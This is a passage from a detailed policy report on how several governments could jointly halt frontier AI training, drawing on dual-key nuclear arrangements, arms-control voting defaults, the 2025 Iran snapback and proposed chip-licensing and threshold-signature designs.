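| Two keys to launch a missile | No launch | No launch | Launch |
| Two keys to halt training | Training continues | Training continues | Training stops |
| Two keys to continue training | Training stops | Training stops | Training continues |

The precedent therefore supports requiring both governments to consent before training can continue, so that either can halt it by withholding approval, just as either could prevent the launch of a Thor missile. It does not support requiring both governments to vote for a halt.

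Even with the keys arranged in this way, a halt on AI training would come under more pressure than the lock on the Thor missiles did. Both governments wanted the Thors to stay on the ground in peacetime, where they could deter an attack without being launched, so they rarely had a reason to evade the lock. Idle chips lose money every day, and a government that has to approve training for months on end while its companies pay for the hardware would be under constant pressure to loosen the rules. The Thors came under a milder version of this pressure. Little more than two years after the agreement, the warheads were mounted on the missiles to make them ready faster, which weakened the custody that the United States government had promised Congress.

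Not launching by default kept a missile from starting a war by mistake, but NATO planners feared that a blocked launch during a Soviet attack would also be a catastrophe. A government that suspects a rival of training AI in secret would see a halt in much the same way.

#### A veto over some weapons

Host countries gained a veto only over the American weapons on their soil. Britain had the strongest position of any ally, with an understanding that the president and prime minister would decide jointly before certain American forces in Britain used nuclear weapons. American officials were careful to record that this did not cover forces elsewhere. The roughly 100 bombs now in Europe are about 2% of the 5,000 or so warheads in the American inventory, including retired ones, so the United States could still use almost all of its nuclear forces if every host refused to cooperate.

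The United States and Britain had made a much stronger promise in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, while the bomb was still in development. They agreed not to use it against others "without each other's consent". Britain raised no objection before the attack on Hiroshima, so nobody knows whether an objection would have stopped it. The agreement does show that an American government could accept, at least on paper, a foreign veto over an entire class of weapon, though it gave that veto to a close wartime partner and before it had any such weapons.

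An AI arrangement modelled on NATO's would let a host country block training in American-owned data centres on its territory, but not in data centres in the United States. A developer could move a blocked run back home, so the veto would do more to keep the host from being involved than to protect the world from the run. A shared power to halt all frontier training would also have to cover sites in the United States, which is closer to the promise of 1943 than to anything the United States conceded to its NATO hosts.

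#### Who has the machine

Britain had the stronger position because the Thor missiles stood on British bases, surrounded by British crews. It could prevent a launch by refusing to take part. The American veto depended on an officer with a key and on the good faith of the British crews, who outnumbered him.

A host country may have a veto without holding a key. The cruise missiles of the 1980s had no dual key, but the preferred plan was to move them to firing areas outside their bases before launch. The Americans needed the host authorities' help to do this, which gave the hosts what a US Senate report called an "effective potential veto". Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, has claimed a personal veto over the use of Russian nuclear weapons stationed in his country, but Kristensen and colleagues found it unclear how much influence Belarus has.

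A country can also keep possession of weapons after the agreement that put them there has ended. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left more than 6,000 nuclear weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Russia got them back because the three countries agreed to return them, and the last weapons did not leave until November 1996.

A government can stop an AI training run on its own territory by cutting the power, so it needs a key only for runs in other countries, where someone else controls the chips, employs the engineers and has time to attack the lock. If the United States and China each held a key to the other's data centres, each would be in the position of the American officer at a Thor base, whose presence made it hard to arm a warhead unnoticed but who could not have held off the squadron. Whether keys built into chips could do better depends on how well they resist an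 owner trying to remove them. Wiesner left the same problem unsolved for a stolen bomb.

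## How arms-control treaties vote: chemical weapons, nuclear tests and Iran

At the Thor bases, two governments shared a decision, and either could block it. Treaties with dozens of members usually settle disputes by vote, so their drafters have to choose a default outcome for when a vote falls short. This default can matter more than the number of votes required. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and a 2015 UN resolution on Iran all allow intrusive action against a state that objects, but their defaults differ.

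| Decision | Question put to the vote | Votes needed | Result if the vote falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Cancel the inspection? | 31 of 41 | The inspection goes ahead |
| Nuclear test-ban inspection | Start the inspection? | 30 of 51 | No inspection |
| UN sanctions, ordinary rule | Impose sanctions? | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | No sanctions |
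| UN sanctions on Iran, 2015 rule | Keep sanctions lifted? | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | Sanctions return |

### Cancelling a chemical weapons inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries it out, mostly inspects sites that governments have declared. Under the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in that state's territory, declared or not.

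The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to its Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. Preparations begin as soon as the Director-General confirms that the request is complete, and the accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The Council can cancel the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Cancelling requires the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, which means at least 31.

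The accuser and the accused may not vote, but the threshold stays the same. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to cancel the inspection. It therefore goes ahead if any nine of them vote against cancelling, abstain or are absent (39 − 31 + 1 = 9). No member has a veto, so a great power trying to shield an ally would have to persuade 30 other governments in half a day.

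This default covers only fact-finding. After the inspectors report, the Council has to decide whether the state broke the convention and what to do about it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general voting rules, these decisions need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so a state that could not keep inspectors out could still avoid consequences if 14 members declined to act against it.

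No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although members have had grounds for suspicion. After Syria joined in 2013, several members accused it of chemical attacks, but the OPCW investigated through a separate fact-finding mission, which its Director-General set up in 2014.

Diplomats and analysts have offered several reasons why no member has requested an inspection of another in almost three decades. An accuser has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which could expose its intelligence sources. If inspectors arrived too late or searched the wrong building, they would appear to clear a guilty state, which would embarrass the accuser. The accused could retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's own sites. After an inspection, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one, and may consider making it pay part of the cost.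 Members also have gentler methods, such as asking the Council to obtain an explanation, which the other state must provide within 10 days. And after so long without a request, the first one would look like an unusually grave accusation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it very hard for other states to block a challenge inspection, but one government still has to accuse another to start one. A halt on AI training that began at one state's demand, unless a large majority cancelled it, could also go unused because it would require an accusation. Approvals that expire on their own avoid this problem. Challenge inspections may deter cheating without being used, but the lack of requests cannot show whether they do.

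States would probably also hesitate to apply such a strong default to a halt, because a mistaken halt could idle 100,000 chips. A mistaken inspection, by contrast, disrupts the accused state for a few days and perhaps exposes some secrets, which the state is allowed to protect by shielding equipment unrelated to the convention.

### Thirty votes to inspect a suspected nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996 but has not entered into force, would ban all nuclear explosions. A network of stations monitors for tests, and any member could request an on-site inspection to find out whether a suspicious event was a nuclear explosion (Peace and Health Blog, 2026). An Executive Council of 51 states would have 96 hours to decide on the request, and approval would need at least 30 votes (treaty text, CTBTO).

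An inspection of a suspected nuclear test needs yes votes from 30 of the 51 members, so an absence counts against it. The suspected state can avoid an inspection if 22 members vote no, abstain or stay away (51 − 30 + 1 = 22). An inspection for suspected chemical weapons production goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Council vote against it, so an absence counts in its favour.

The test-ban negotiators knew the chemical weapons rule, which had been agreed only a few years earlier. The United States and several other Western countries wanted a similar "red light" procedure, in which inspections would go ahead unless the Council stopped them. China wanted a "green light" procedure, in which each inspection would need the votes of two-thirds of the Council, or 34 members. It objected to requests based on satellites and other national intelligence, which only a few countries could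 gather, and it feared that rivals would use inspections to spy on its military sites.

The five nuclear powers settled significant parts of the test ban treaty's scope and verification in deals among themselves, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). A June 1996 draft required a simple majority of the Council, or 26 votes, to approve an inspection. China held out for more, and that summer it agreed with the United States on 30, halfway between a simple majority and a two-thirds majority of 34.

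A slower procedure was easier to accept for nuclear tests than for chemical weapons because the evidence lasts longer. A government can clear out a chemical laboratory overnight, but an underground nuclear explosion leaves a cavity and radioactive gases that may seep out for weeks. False alarms are also a bigger danger with nuclear tests, because seismic stations detect many earthquakes and mine blasts, and an inspection could cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. The threshold of 30 votes was a compromise between two governments, and these physical facts alone would not have produced it.

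Inspectors must send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all members, 26 states, votes within 72 hours to end it, though drilling for radioactive samples needs 26 votes in favour. An AI treaty could similarly require many votes to impose a halt but then keep it in place until a majority voted to lift it.

These rules have never applied because the treaty is not in force. It takes effect only after ratification by all 44 states listed in one of its annexes, which were chosen because they had nuclear reactors. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring stations already operate, but there is no Executive Council to receive an inspection request. Each of the 44 states can keep the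 whole treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it, which is a stronger power than the two-thirds threshold for inspections that China sought and failed to get.

### Reversing the Security Council's veto

The UN Security Council has five permanent members, with Russia now in the Soviet seat, and ten members that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. To impose sanctions, it needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member can abstain without blocking the decision. Procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, also need nine votes, but no state can veto them. In 1946, Bernard Baruch wanted to abolish the veto on sanctions for atomic violations.

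In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke its promises, but under the Council's ordinary voting rule Russia or China could have vetoed the move.

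Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, solved the problem by having the Council vote on keeping sanctions lifted rather than on restoring them. Sievers and Daws (2020) describe the procedure, which became known as the snapback, in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme brings attention*. It begins when a state in the deal notifies the Council of an issue it believes is significant non-performance. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within 10 days, the Council's president must do so. Unless the Council adopts the resolution, six sanctions resolutions from 2006 to 2010 apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

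A veto could therefore block only the resolution that would have kept sanctions lifted. Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". France, for example, could notify the Council and then veto the resolution, restoring the sanctions even if the other 14 members wanted them to stay lifted. Any seven of the fifteen members, including elected ones, could also restore the sanctions by withholding their support, because the resolution would then fall short of the nine votes it needed.

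Russia and China accepted this in advance when the Council adopted Resolution 2231 unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). They may have agreed because the rule applied only to Iran and was due to expire after ten years. Both kept their vetoes over sanctions on themselves. The resolution is still evidence that all five permanent members will sometimes agree to a binding rule under which their vetoes cannot protect a partner.

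### The votes of September 2025

The United States had tried to use the snapback in August 2020, two years after President Trump withdrew it from the deal. It argued that it still had the right to do so because Resolution 2231 named it as a participant. Almost every other Council member, including Britain and France, said a country that had left the deal could not invoke its penalties. The Council adopted no resolution in the next 30 days, but the UN did not treat the sanctions as restored. The procedure worked only if other states accepted that the country starting it had the right to do so.

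On 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the resolution was due to expire, France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. They cited a stockpile of highly enriched uranium that International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors could not account for, amounting to more than nine "significant quantities", each roughly enough for a bomb.

During the 30 days, the three governments offered to support an extension of the sanctions relief if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed the concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. France considered the agreement insufficient because Iran had still not been open about where about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were.

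South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward the required resolution, and the Council voted on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, Britain and the United States voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favour and received four (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*), so it would have failed even if no state had a veto.

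Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026, to give diplomacy more time. On 26 September the same four states voted for the extension, the same nine voted against, and the same two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The 30 days ended the next evening in New York.

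The outcome depended on the default. Under the ordinary rule, the three European governments would have needed a new resolution to impose sanctions. If every state had held to its position, the nine that voted against relief would have supplied exactly the nine votes required, but Russia and China would have vetoed the resolution, and Iran would have faced no UN sanctions.

Russia could not win the vote, so it denied that the vote had any effect. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," its representative told the Council on 26 September. Russia argues, more fully in the UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), that the European letter was not a valid notification because the three governments had broken the deal themselves and had not used the deal's dispute procedure before going to the Council. China, Iran and Russia's *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025) restated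 their common position on the day when, in their view, Resolution 2231 expired and the Council's work on the Iranian nuclear issue ended. Iran's Mission to the UN likened the European notification to the failed American attempt of 2020.

Britain answered that the resolution required only a notification by a participant. The text supports this, since the test is only what the notifying state "believes". Russia's point about the dispute procedure is more arguable. The Europeans had opened that procedure in January 2020, and Sievers and Daws note that its time limit was soon extended with no new deadline, so it was open to dispute whether they had completed it. Resolution 2231 appointed no one to settle such a question. The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as restored on 27 September and put the sanctions list back online, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear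 Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Russia called that unlawful too.

A reversed default therefore shifts the dispute from the vote to whatever triggers the countdown. Drafters of a similar rule for AI would need to specify who decides whether a complaint is valid, before a great power has an interest in the answer.

### Sanctions without monitors

In September 2025 the American analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel of experts that had once tracked violations. They have not managed to do so, so the snapback has failed by that test.

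Resolution 2231 reversed the default only for the decision to restore sanctions. The many decisions needed to run them still followed the usual rules. The Council's sanctions committee on Iran, which most members consider restored, decides by consensus, so any of its 15 members can block it. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) says the committee held no meetings in its first nine months. China and Russia apparently blocked the appointment of eight proposed experts and an update to the list of sanctioned people and companies, and they objected to the committee's own report on its activities.

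They could not stop the Council from discussing the matter, because its agenda is a procedural question. In June 2026 the members voted 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, to hold a meeting on the committee, but the meeting had no report to consider.

The dispute then spread to subjects unrelated to Iran. The Council divides its committee chairs among its members each year. By August it had still not agreed on the chairs for 2026, Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*. Russia blamed the European members for insisting that the list include the Iran committee.

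On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year, though the panel existed only on paper. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Eleven votes were not enough to keep the panel, although nine votes against sanctions relief had been enough to restore the sanctions a year earlier. France has said it will study how to enforce the sanctions without the panel. One option is to monitor them from outside the UN, as a group of countries has done for North Korea since a Russian veto ended the UN panel on that country in 2024.

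The restored sanctions have still had some effect. The UN regards the asset freeze, the arms embargo and the missile restrictions as binding on every member, which gives willing governments a legal basis for enforcing them. The committee received 13 requests to exempt assets from the freeze and objected to none, so some governments evidently took the freeze seriously. China and Russia answered each request by repeating that they did not consider themselves bound. According to VOA, the US government broadcaster, the United States has accused Russia of breaking the sanctions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. Without the panel, the Council has no independent experts to check such a claim.

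Sievers and Daws pointed out in 2020 that Resolution 2231 did not explicitly say which body would manage restored sanctions. They also described "negative consensus", a rule some sanctions committees have occasionally used, under which a proposal passes unless every member rejects it. If the 2015 negotiators had applied that rule to appointing experts, Russia and China could not have blocked the appointments by themselves, although they could still have refused to cooperate. A body with power to halt AI training would need similar rules for appointing and paying inspectors and renewing their mandate, or a great power that lost the main vote could still disable it.

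Better rules would not make a great power obey, and disobedience would weaken a halt more than it weakens sanctions. Sanctions that most of the world applies still cost Iran money even if Russia and China trade with it. If most countries obeyed a valid order to stop training and two great powers did not, the order would hold back only the countries that obeyed, and each of them would then have a reason to start training again.

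## AI chips that stop unless their licence is renewed

A great power that loses a vote can ignore an order to stop training, as Russia and China have ignored the restored sanctions on Iran. Offline licensing would make disobedience harder because AI chips would lock automatically when their operating licences expired. An outside authority would sign the licences, and several governments could share control of the signature.

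Researchers first proposed offline licensing as a way to make smuggled chips useless. James Petrie has since published two detailed designs. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version for chips already in use, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger one for future chips. Both papers leave open who should sign the licences.

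The chips have to lock by default, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. A chip that needs regular permission stops wherever it is when that permission runs out, so training continues only with ongoing consent. States that preferred to vote on halting training could renew licences automatically until enough of them objected, which is close to what Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Even then, the chips would stop if the system that signs the licences failed.

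### One licence, from request to lock

In the 2025 design, a chip cannot compute when its owner first switches it on, because its allowance of permitted work starts at zero. Each licence then follows the same cycle:

1. The chip generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that it has not used before.
2. The owner sends the nonce to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that nonce alone, and returns it.
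4. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. If the signature is genuine, the chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the chip locks until a new licence arrives.

The nonce prevents an owner from using a licence twice, since each request contains a different number. Petrie put the chance of an accidental match with an earlier licence at about 10⁻²⁵, even after 36 trillion licences.

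The 2024 design used serial numbers instead. A chip accepted only a licence issued for that chip, with a higher serial number than any it had already used. The authority could therefore issue several licences in advance, but an owner could stockpile them and keep training after the authority stopped issuing them. Petrie suggested that regulators withhold new licences until the chip supplied signed evidence that it had used the old ones.

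Both designs limit each licence by how much work the chip does rather than by date. Petrie's 2024 sample licence allowed 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations. At 1.7 to 2 billion cycles a second, it would last six or seven days. Counting work suits a halt because an owner could stretch out the final licence by slowing the chips, but could not get more training from it.

An expired licence could slow chips instead of stopping them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme from the RAND Corporation in which chips fall to 1% of their normal performance when a licence expires. A cluster of 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000, and a 116-day training run would take almost 32 years. Operators could still save their work, and a mistaken slowdown would do less damage than a complete shutdown.

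### From firmware to circuits

The two designs differ mainly in where the chip checks the licence. Petrie's 2024 design puts the check in firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, so that an update could add it to chips already sold. The 2025 design spreads the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and needs its own licence.

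| | Firmware design (2024) | Embedded off-switches (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Security features needed | Firmware that the owner cannot alter or replace with an older version; memory that the owner cannot rewrite | New circuits with a random number generator and a built-in public key |
| Chips covered | Suitable chips already sold, and new ones | Future generations only |
| Estimated time | Within a year, at best | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread |
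| Main weakness | Physical attacks on the chip | No working prototype |

The blocks would take up little room. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Because the check is spread across the blocks, one failure does not unlock the chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

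Nobody has tested either design on an AI chip. Petrie wrote the firmware paper from public documents, without access to the chips' internal details, and guessed that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months. The embedded version needs the cooperation of the leading chip designers, and a fault in the embedded block could stop an authorised chip from running.

The main adversary Petrie considered in 2025 was a secret private project with a billion dollars, trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Petrie described resisting a government that holds the chips as the "ambitious" goal. A treaty would need chips that meet this goal, because the state trying to escape a halt may hold the chips, as Britain held the Thor missiles, and may even make them.

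*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends a lower standard, in which tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras in a similar way. Chips that meet this standard are easier to build, but the evidence helps only where inspectors have access, which they would not have in a hidden data centre.

The owner of the chips also has to trust the lock. A block with a hidden flaw could leak data or let someone else shut down the chip, a fear that has already shaped how governments treat foreign chips. Petrie proposes auditing the design and physically inspecting a sample of finished chips. The nonces may also cause suspicion. Sending them out at each renewal takes about 10 kilobytes of data, presumably per chip, or roughly a gigabyte for 100,000 chips. A developer that keeps its data centre off the internet to protect its secrets might not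 want that much random-looking data to leave the building.

### Splitting the signing key

If one government held the only private key for signing licences, it could halt everyone's training and exempt its own. In 2024 Petrie suggested that each licence might need signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. With five states, two-thirds means four signatures, so any two could stop a run by refusing to sign.

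States could share the power to sign in two ways. Each could have its own key, and the chip would count the valid signatures. Alternatively, they could split a single key into shares, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To let any three of five states recover a secret number S, a trusted dealer picks two random numbers, a and b, and gives state number x the value

f(x) = S + ax + bx².

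Three points determine such a curve, so any three states can work out S. Two states learn nothing about S, because their two points fit a curve for every possible value of it. Suppose S = 7, a = 2 and b = 1. The first three states receive 10, 15 and 22, and they recover the secret as 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit. Newer methods also let the holders sign together without ever assembling the key in one place.

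Separate keys show clearly which states signed. But the 2025 design builds the public keys into the chip's circuits so that nobody can swap them. If a state left the treaty or lost its key, the others could not replace that state's key on chips already made. Shares of a single key are more flexible, because the holders can issue a new set to a different group of states without changing the public key on the chip. The old holders would have to destroy their shares, or any three of them could still sign.

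A different proposal, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), requires approval only at the start of a training run. The chips begin working once all parties have cryptographically approved the workload, so any party can block a run before it begins. Unless the approval also expires, no party can stop the run afterwards, when evidence of danger is more likely to appear.

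### The internet's root key

Keyholders from many countries have jointly operated the root key of the internet's domain name system since 2010. The system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures so that a computer can detect a forged answer. The signatures form a chain that leads up to the single root key, which ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages at two sites in the United States. ICANN (2010) announced that volunteers from more than ten countries attended the first key ceremony in Culpeper, Virginia.

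The root key is kept in a secure device that works only after people insert three of seven smart cards. According to the hosting company Stackscale, the cards are in safe-deposit boxes that each need two keys, one held by a volunteer called a crypto officer and the other by ICANN's ceremony administrator. Each site has its own seven officers. Any three can supply enough cards, so to block a ceremony, at least five of the seven would have to withhold their keys (7 − 3 + 1 = 5). ICANN can block a ceremony alone because it controls the buildings and the second key to every box.

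At each ceremony, the root key signs the working keys that the company Verisign uses to sign the root's records. The ceremonies are quarterly because Verisign changes these keys every three months. Kolkman (2017), one of the officers at Culpeper, called the ceremonies "remarkably uneventful" in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*.

The organisers leave room for mishaps. Four officers came to the April 2025 ceremony, according to one of them, writing for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, so it could have gone ahead with one fewer. The schedule for *Root KSK Ceremony 56* reserved the following day as a backup. The organisers also sign keys well ahead. *DNSSEC Information* gave 12 November 2026 as the date for signing the keys for the first quarter of 2027, 50 days before that quarter begins.

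In April 2020 the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling, so several sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN. Its staff held the ceremony and produced signatures for three quarters instead of one. This kept the internet working, but it required the officers to give their keys to the organisation whose conduct they were supposed to check. Governments that share the authority to halt AI training would need to decide beforehand whether key holders may do the same in an emergency.

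DNSSEC's three-of-seven rule has worked reliably for 16 years, but its officers are volunteers performing a routine task, and none of them gains if the internet fails. Its record therefore doesn't show whether rivals would keep signing for each other. The officers hold cards that unlock a key, but ICANN keeps the whole key. A state worried about its rivals would probably want its own key, or a share of one, kept on its own territory.

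### Lost and stolen keys

The number of signatures required affects security as well as politics. If three of five states must sign, the chips can still be licensed after two keys are lost, but losing a third would lock them permanently once their allowances ran out. A thief would also need three keys to issue false licences. If all five states had to sign, losing one key would be enough to disable the chips, whereas if only one had to sign, a thief could issue false licences with a single stolen key.

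Petrie's remedies for key loss and key theft work against each other. Keeping backup copies in several places protects against loss, but each copy could be stolen. Using different keys for different batches of chips limits the damage from a theft, but leaves more keys to protect from theft and loss. DNSSEC's designers added a second quorum for backups. In the original arrangement, everyday signing took three volunteers, while rebuilding the root key from its encrypted backup took five from a separate group of seven.

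A government could also destroy its key deliberately. By doing so, three of the five could make a temporary halt permanent for every chip that carried those keys. Other states might value that power in a real emergency, but they would have to trust three governments never to use it as a threat.

### A data centre on seven-day licences

Suppose a data centre trains a model on 100,000 chips, at a combined 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Five states hold keys, and any three can renew the chips' licences. Each set of licences covers seven days of full-speed training, starting at noon on Monday. The states sign the next set at noon on Saturday, to leave two days for mishaps.

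If two states withdraw their consent, the other three keep the run going. If a third withdraws at 11 a.m. on Saturday, the chips lock 49 hours later, on Monday. If it withdraws at 1 p.m., the states have already signed next week's licences, so training continues for almost nine days. In that time the cluster could do about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly eight times the 10²⁵ FLOP at which some proposals begin closer scrutiny of an entire training run.

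If a licence lasts L days and the states sign it G days early, a halt takes effect between G and G + L days after consent ends.

| Licence length | Signed ahead by | Outage it always survives | Delay before a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 to 30 hours |
| 7 days | 2 days | 2 days | 2 to 9 days |
| 30 days | 7 days | 7 days | 7 to 37 days |
| About 13 weeks (DNSSEC's timetable) | About 7 weeks | About 7 weeks | About 7 to 20 weeks |

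A broken cable has the same effect on the chips as a refusal. If the data centre loses its connection on Saturday morning, it has two days to get the licences by another route, even if all five governments want training to continue. Petrie suggests using satellite links or carrying the licences in on a storage device. Because the chips can run through any two-day outage, no vote by the states can guarantee a halt in less than two days, and a faster halt would require someone to cut the power.

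An outage at a keyholder counts as a refusal. If two states' signing systems fail, any one of the other three can stop the run by refusing to sign. If a third system fails and stays down past Monday noon, the chips lock.

A power failure could be worse than either. Both of Petrie's designs erase a chip's remaining allowance when it switches off. A five-minute power cut at noon on Wednesday would erase the five days the chips had left, and under the 2025 design none would restart until three governments had signed new licences. The two-day margin would not protect against this.

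With 1,000 security blocks on each chip, the data centre would need 100 million licences at every renewal, each with three signatures, which is too many for officials to sign in person. Machines would have to produce the licences, while governments decided when to switch the machines on or off. Machines that are always ready can restart a data centre within minutes of a power failure, but they have to keep the private keys in constant use. ICANN's root key, by comparison, normally leaves its safe four times a year.

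### What exists in late 2026

Some chips already have features that the 2024 design requires. According to an Nvidia product document, the H100 checks its firmware before starting and rejects older versions. Petrie inferred from this that the chip could support licensing, though it was unclear whether it had enough spare secure memory to record used licences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers firmware licences possible on current chips, and suggests making each renewal depend on the chip reporting its location or activity. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that older chips may lack the necessary security. External monitors would have to cover those chips, or an operator would have to switch them off.

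The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, built a proof of concept with the company Mithril Security, using existing secure hardware. It protects a model that one firm leases to another, according to the institute, but does not halt training.

Nvidia has built part of the reporting side of such a system. According to Nvidia, its Fleet Intelligence software collects signed measurements from chips and checks daily that nobody has altered their firmware, but it offers these checks only for its two newest chip generations, not for the H100's. On 30 November 2026, the company made the software compulsory for non-American cloud companies that rent out its data-centre chips, so that they can prove where the chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Nvidia counts more than 100,000 chips running the software, according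 to AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026). That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

Fleet Intelligence can only observe. If it revealed that someone had smuggled chips into China, Nvidia could not use it to switch them off, Tom's Hardware reported. Nvidia opposes kill switches in chips, calling them single points of failure. The press calls one of its products, Sentry, a kill switch, but Sentry isolates AI agents that cross security boundaries (Lacsina, 2026, *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue*) and is unrelated to licences.

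Manufacturers already routinely sell chips with locked functions. Intel's On Demand service, for example, lets customers pay to activate features on processors they have bought. Because customers want the licence and Intel alone issues it, the service has never been tested against disagreement between signers or a hostile government.

The closest thing to a working licence check is a small laboratory system. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a gate placed in front of an AI accelerator on a reprogrammable chip. A separate board approves each computing job, and the gate releases a job only if the approval is genuine and unused. In tests with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of 14,700 altered or repeated ones, while adding about ten microseconds to the start of each job. This is good evidence that an external authority can use hardware to enforce single-use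 permission with little delay. But the system has only one authority, which shares a secret key with the gate, and the tests excluded physical attacks. A multilateral halt would need several signers and would have to withstand tampering by the chip's owner.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives control by several signing parties its lowest feasibility rating, "speculative". Nobody has settled how to choose the signatories, how to manage their keys or what should happen when one does not respond. If chip companies began work on the hardware in January 2027 and the table's estimates held, it would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. States that wanted shared control sooner would have to rely on firmware, which gives weaker protection, or station inspectors at the power switch.

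## Chip rules that change only when several states sign

With an operating licence, governments can only let the chips run or lock them. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would let several governments decide what the chips may do. For example, a chip could keep running a hospital's software but block the training of any model above an agreed size. The chip's rules, called its ruleset, would change only when enough states had signed the change.

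### A processor that guards the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the AI chip and its memory sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can check it, encrypt it or block it. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors wipe the device's secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that destroy the chip. The design would be open source, so that rival states could search it for hidden off switches.

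David Dalrymple, who originated the idea, wanted the devices to enforce the rules entirely on their own, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. He and his co-authors now think early versions cannot do this. A chip cannot detect its user's intentions, and nobody can yet define "safe" precisely enough for a chip to check. States would also want to inspect the devices for tampering, which requires a register of owners and locations. A cap on the size of a training run is one of the simplest rules to automate, so the devices are better suited to enforcing a halt than most other AI rules.

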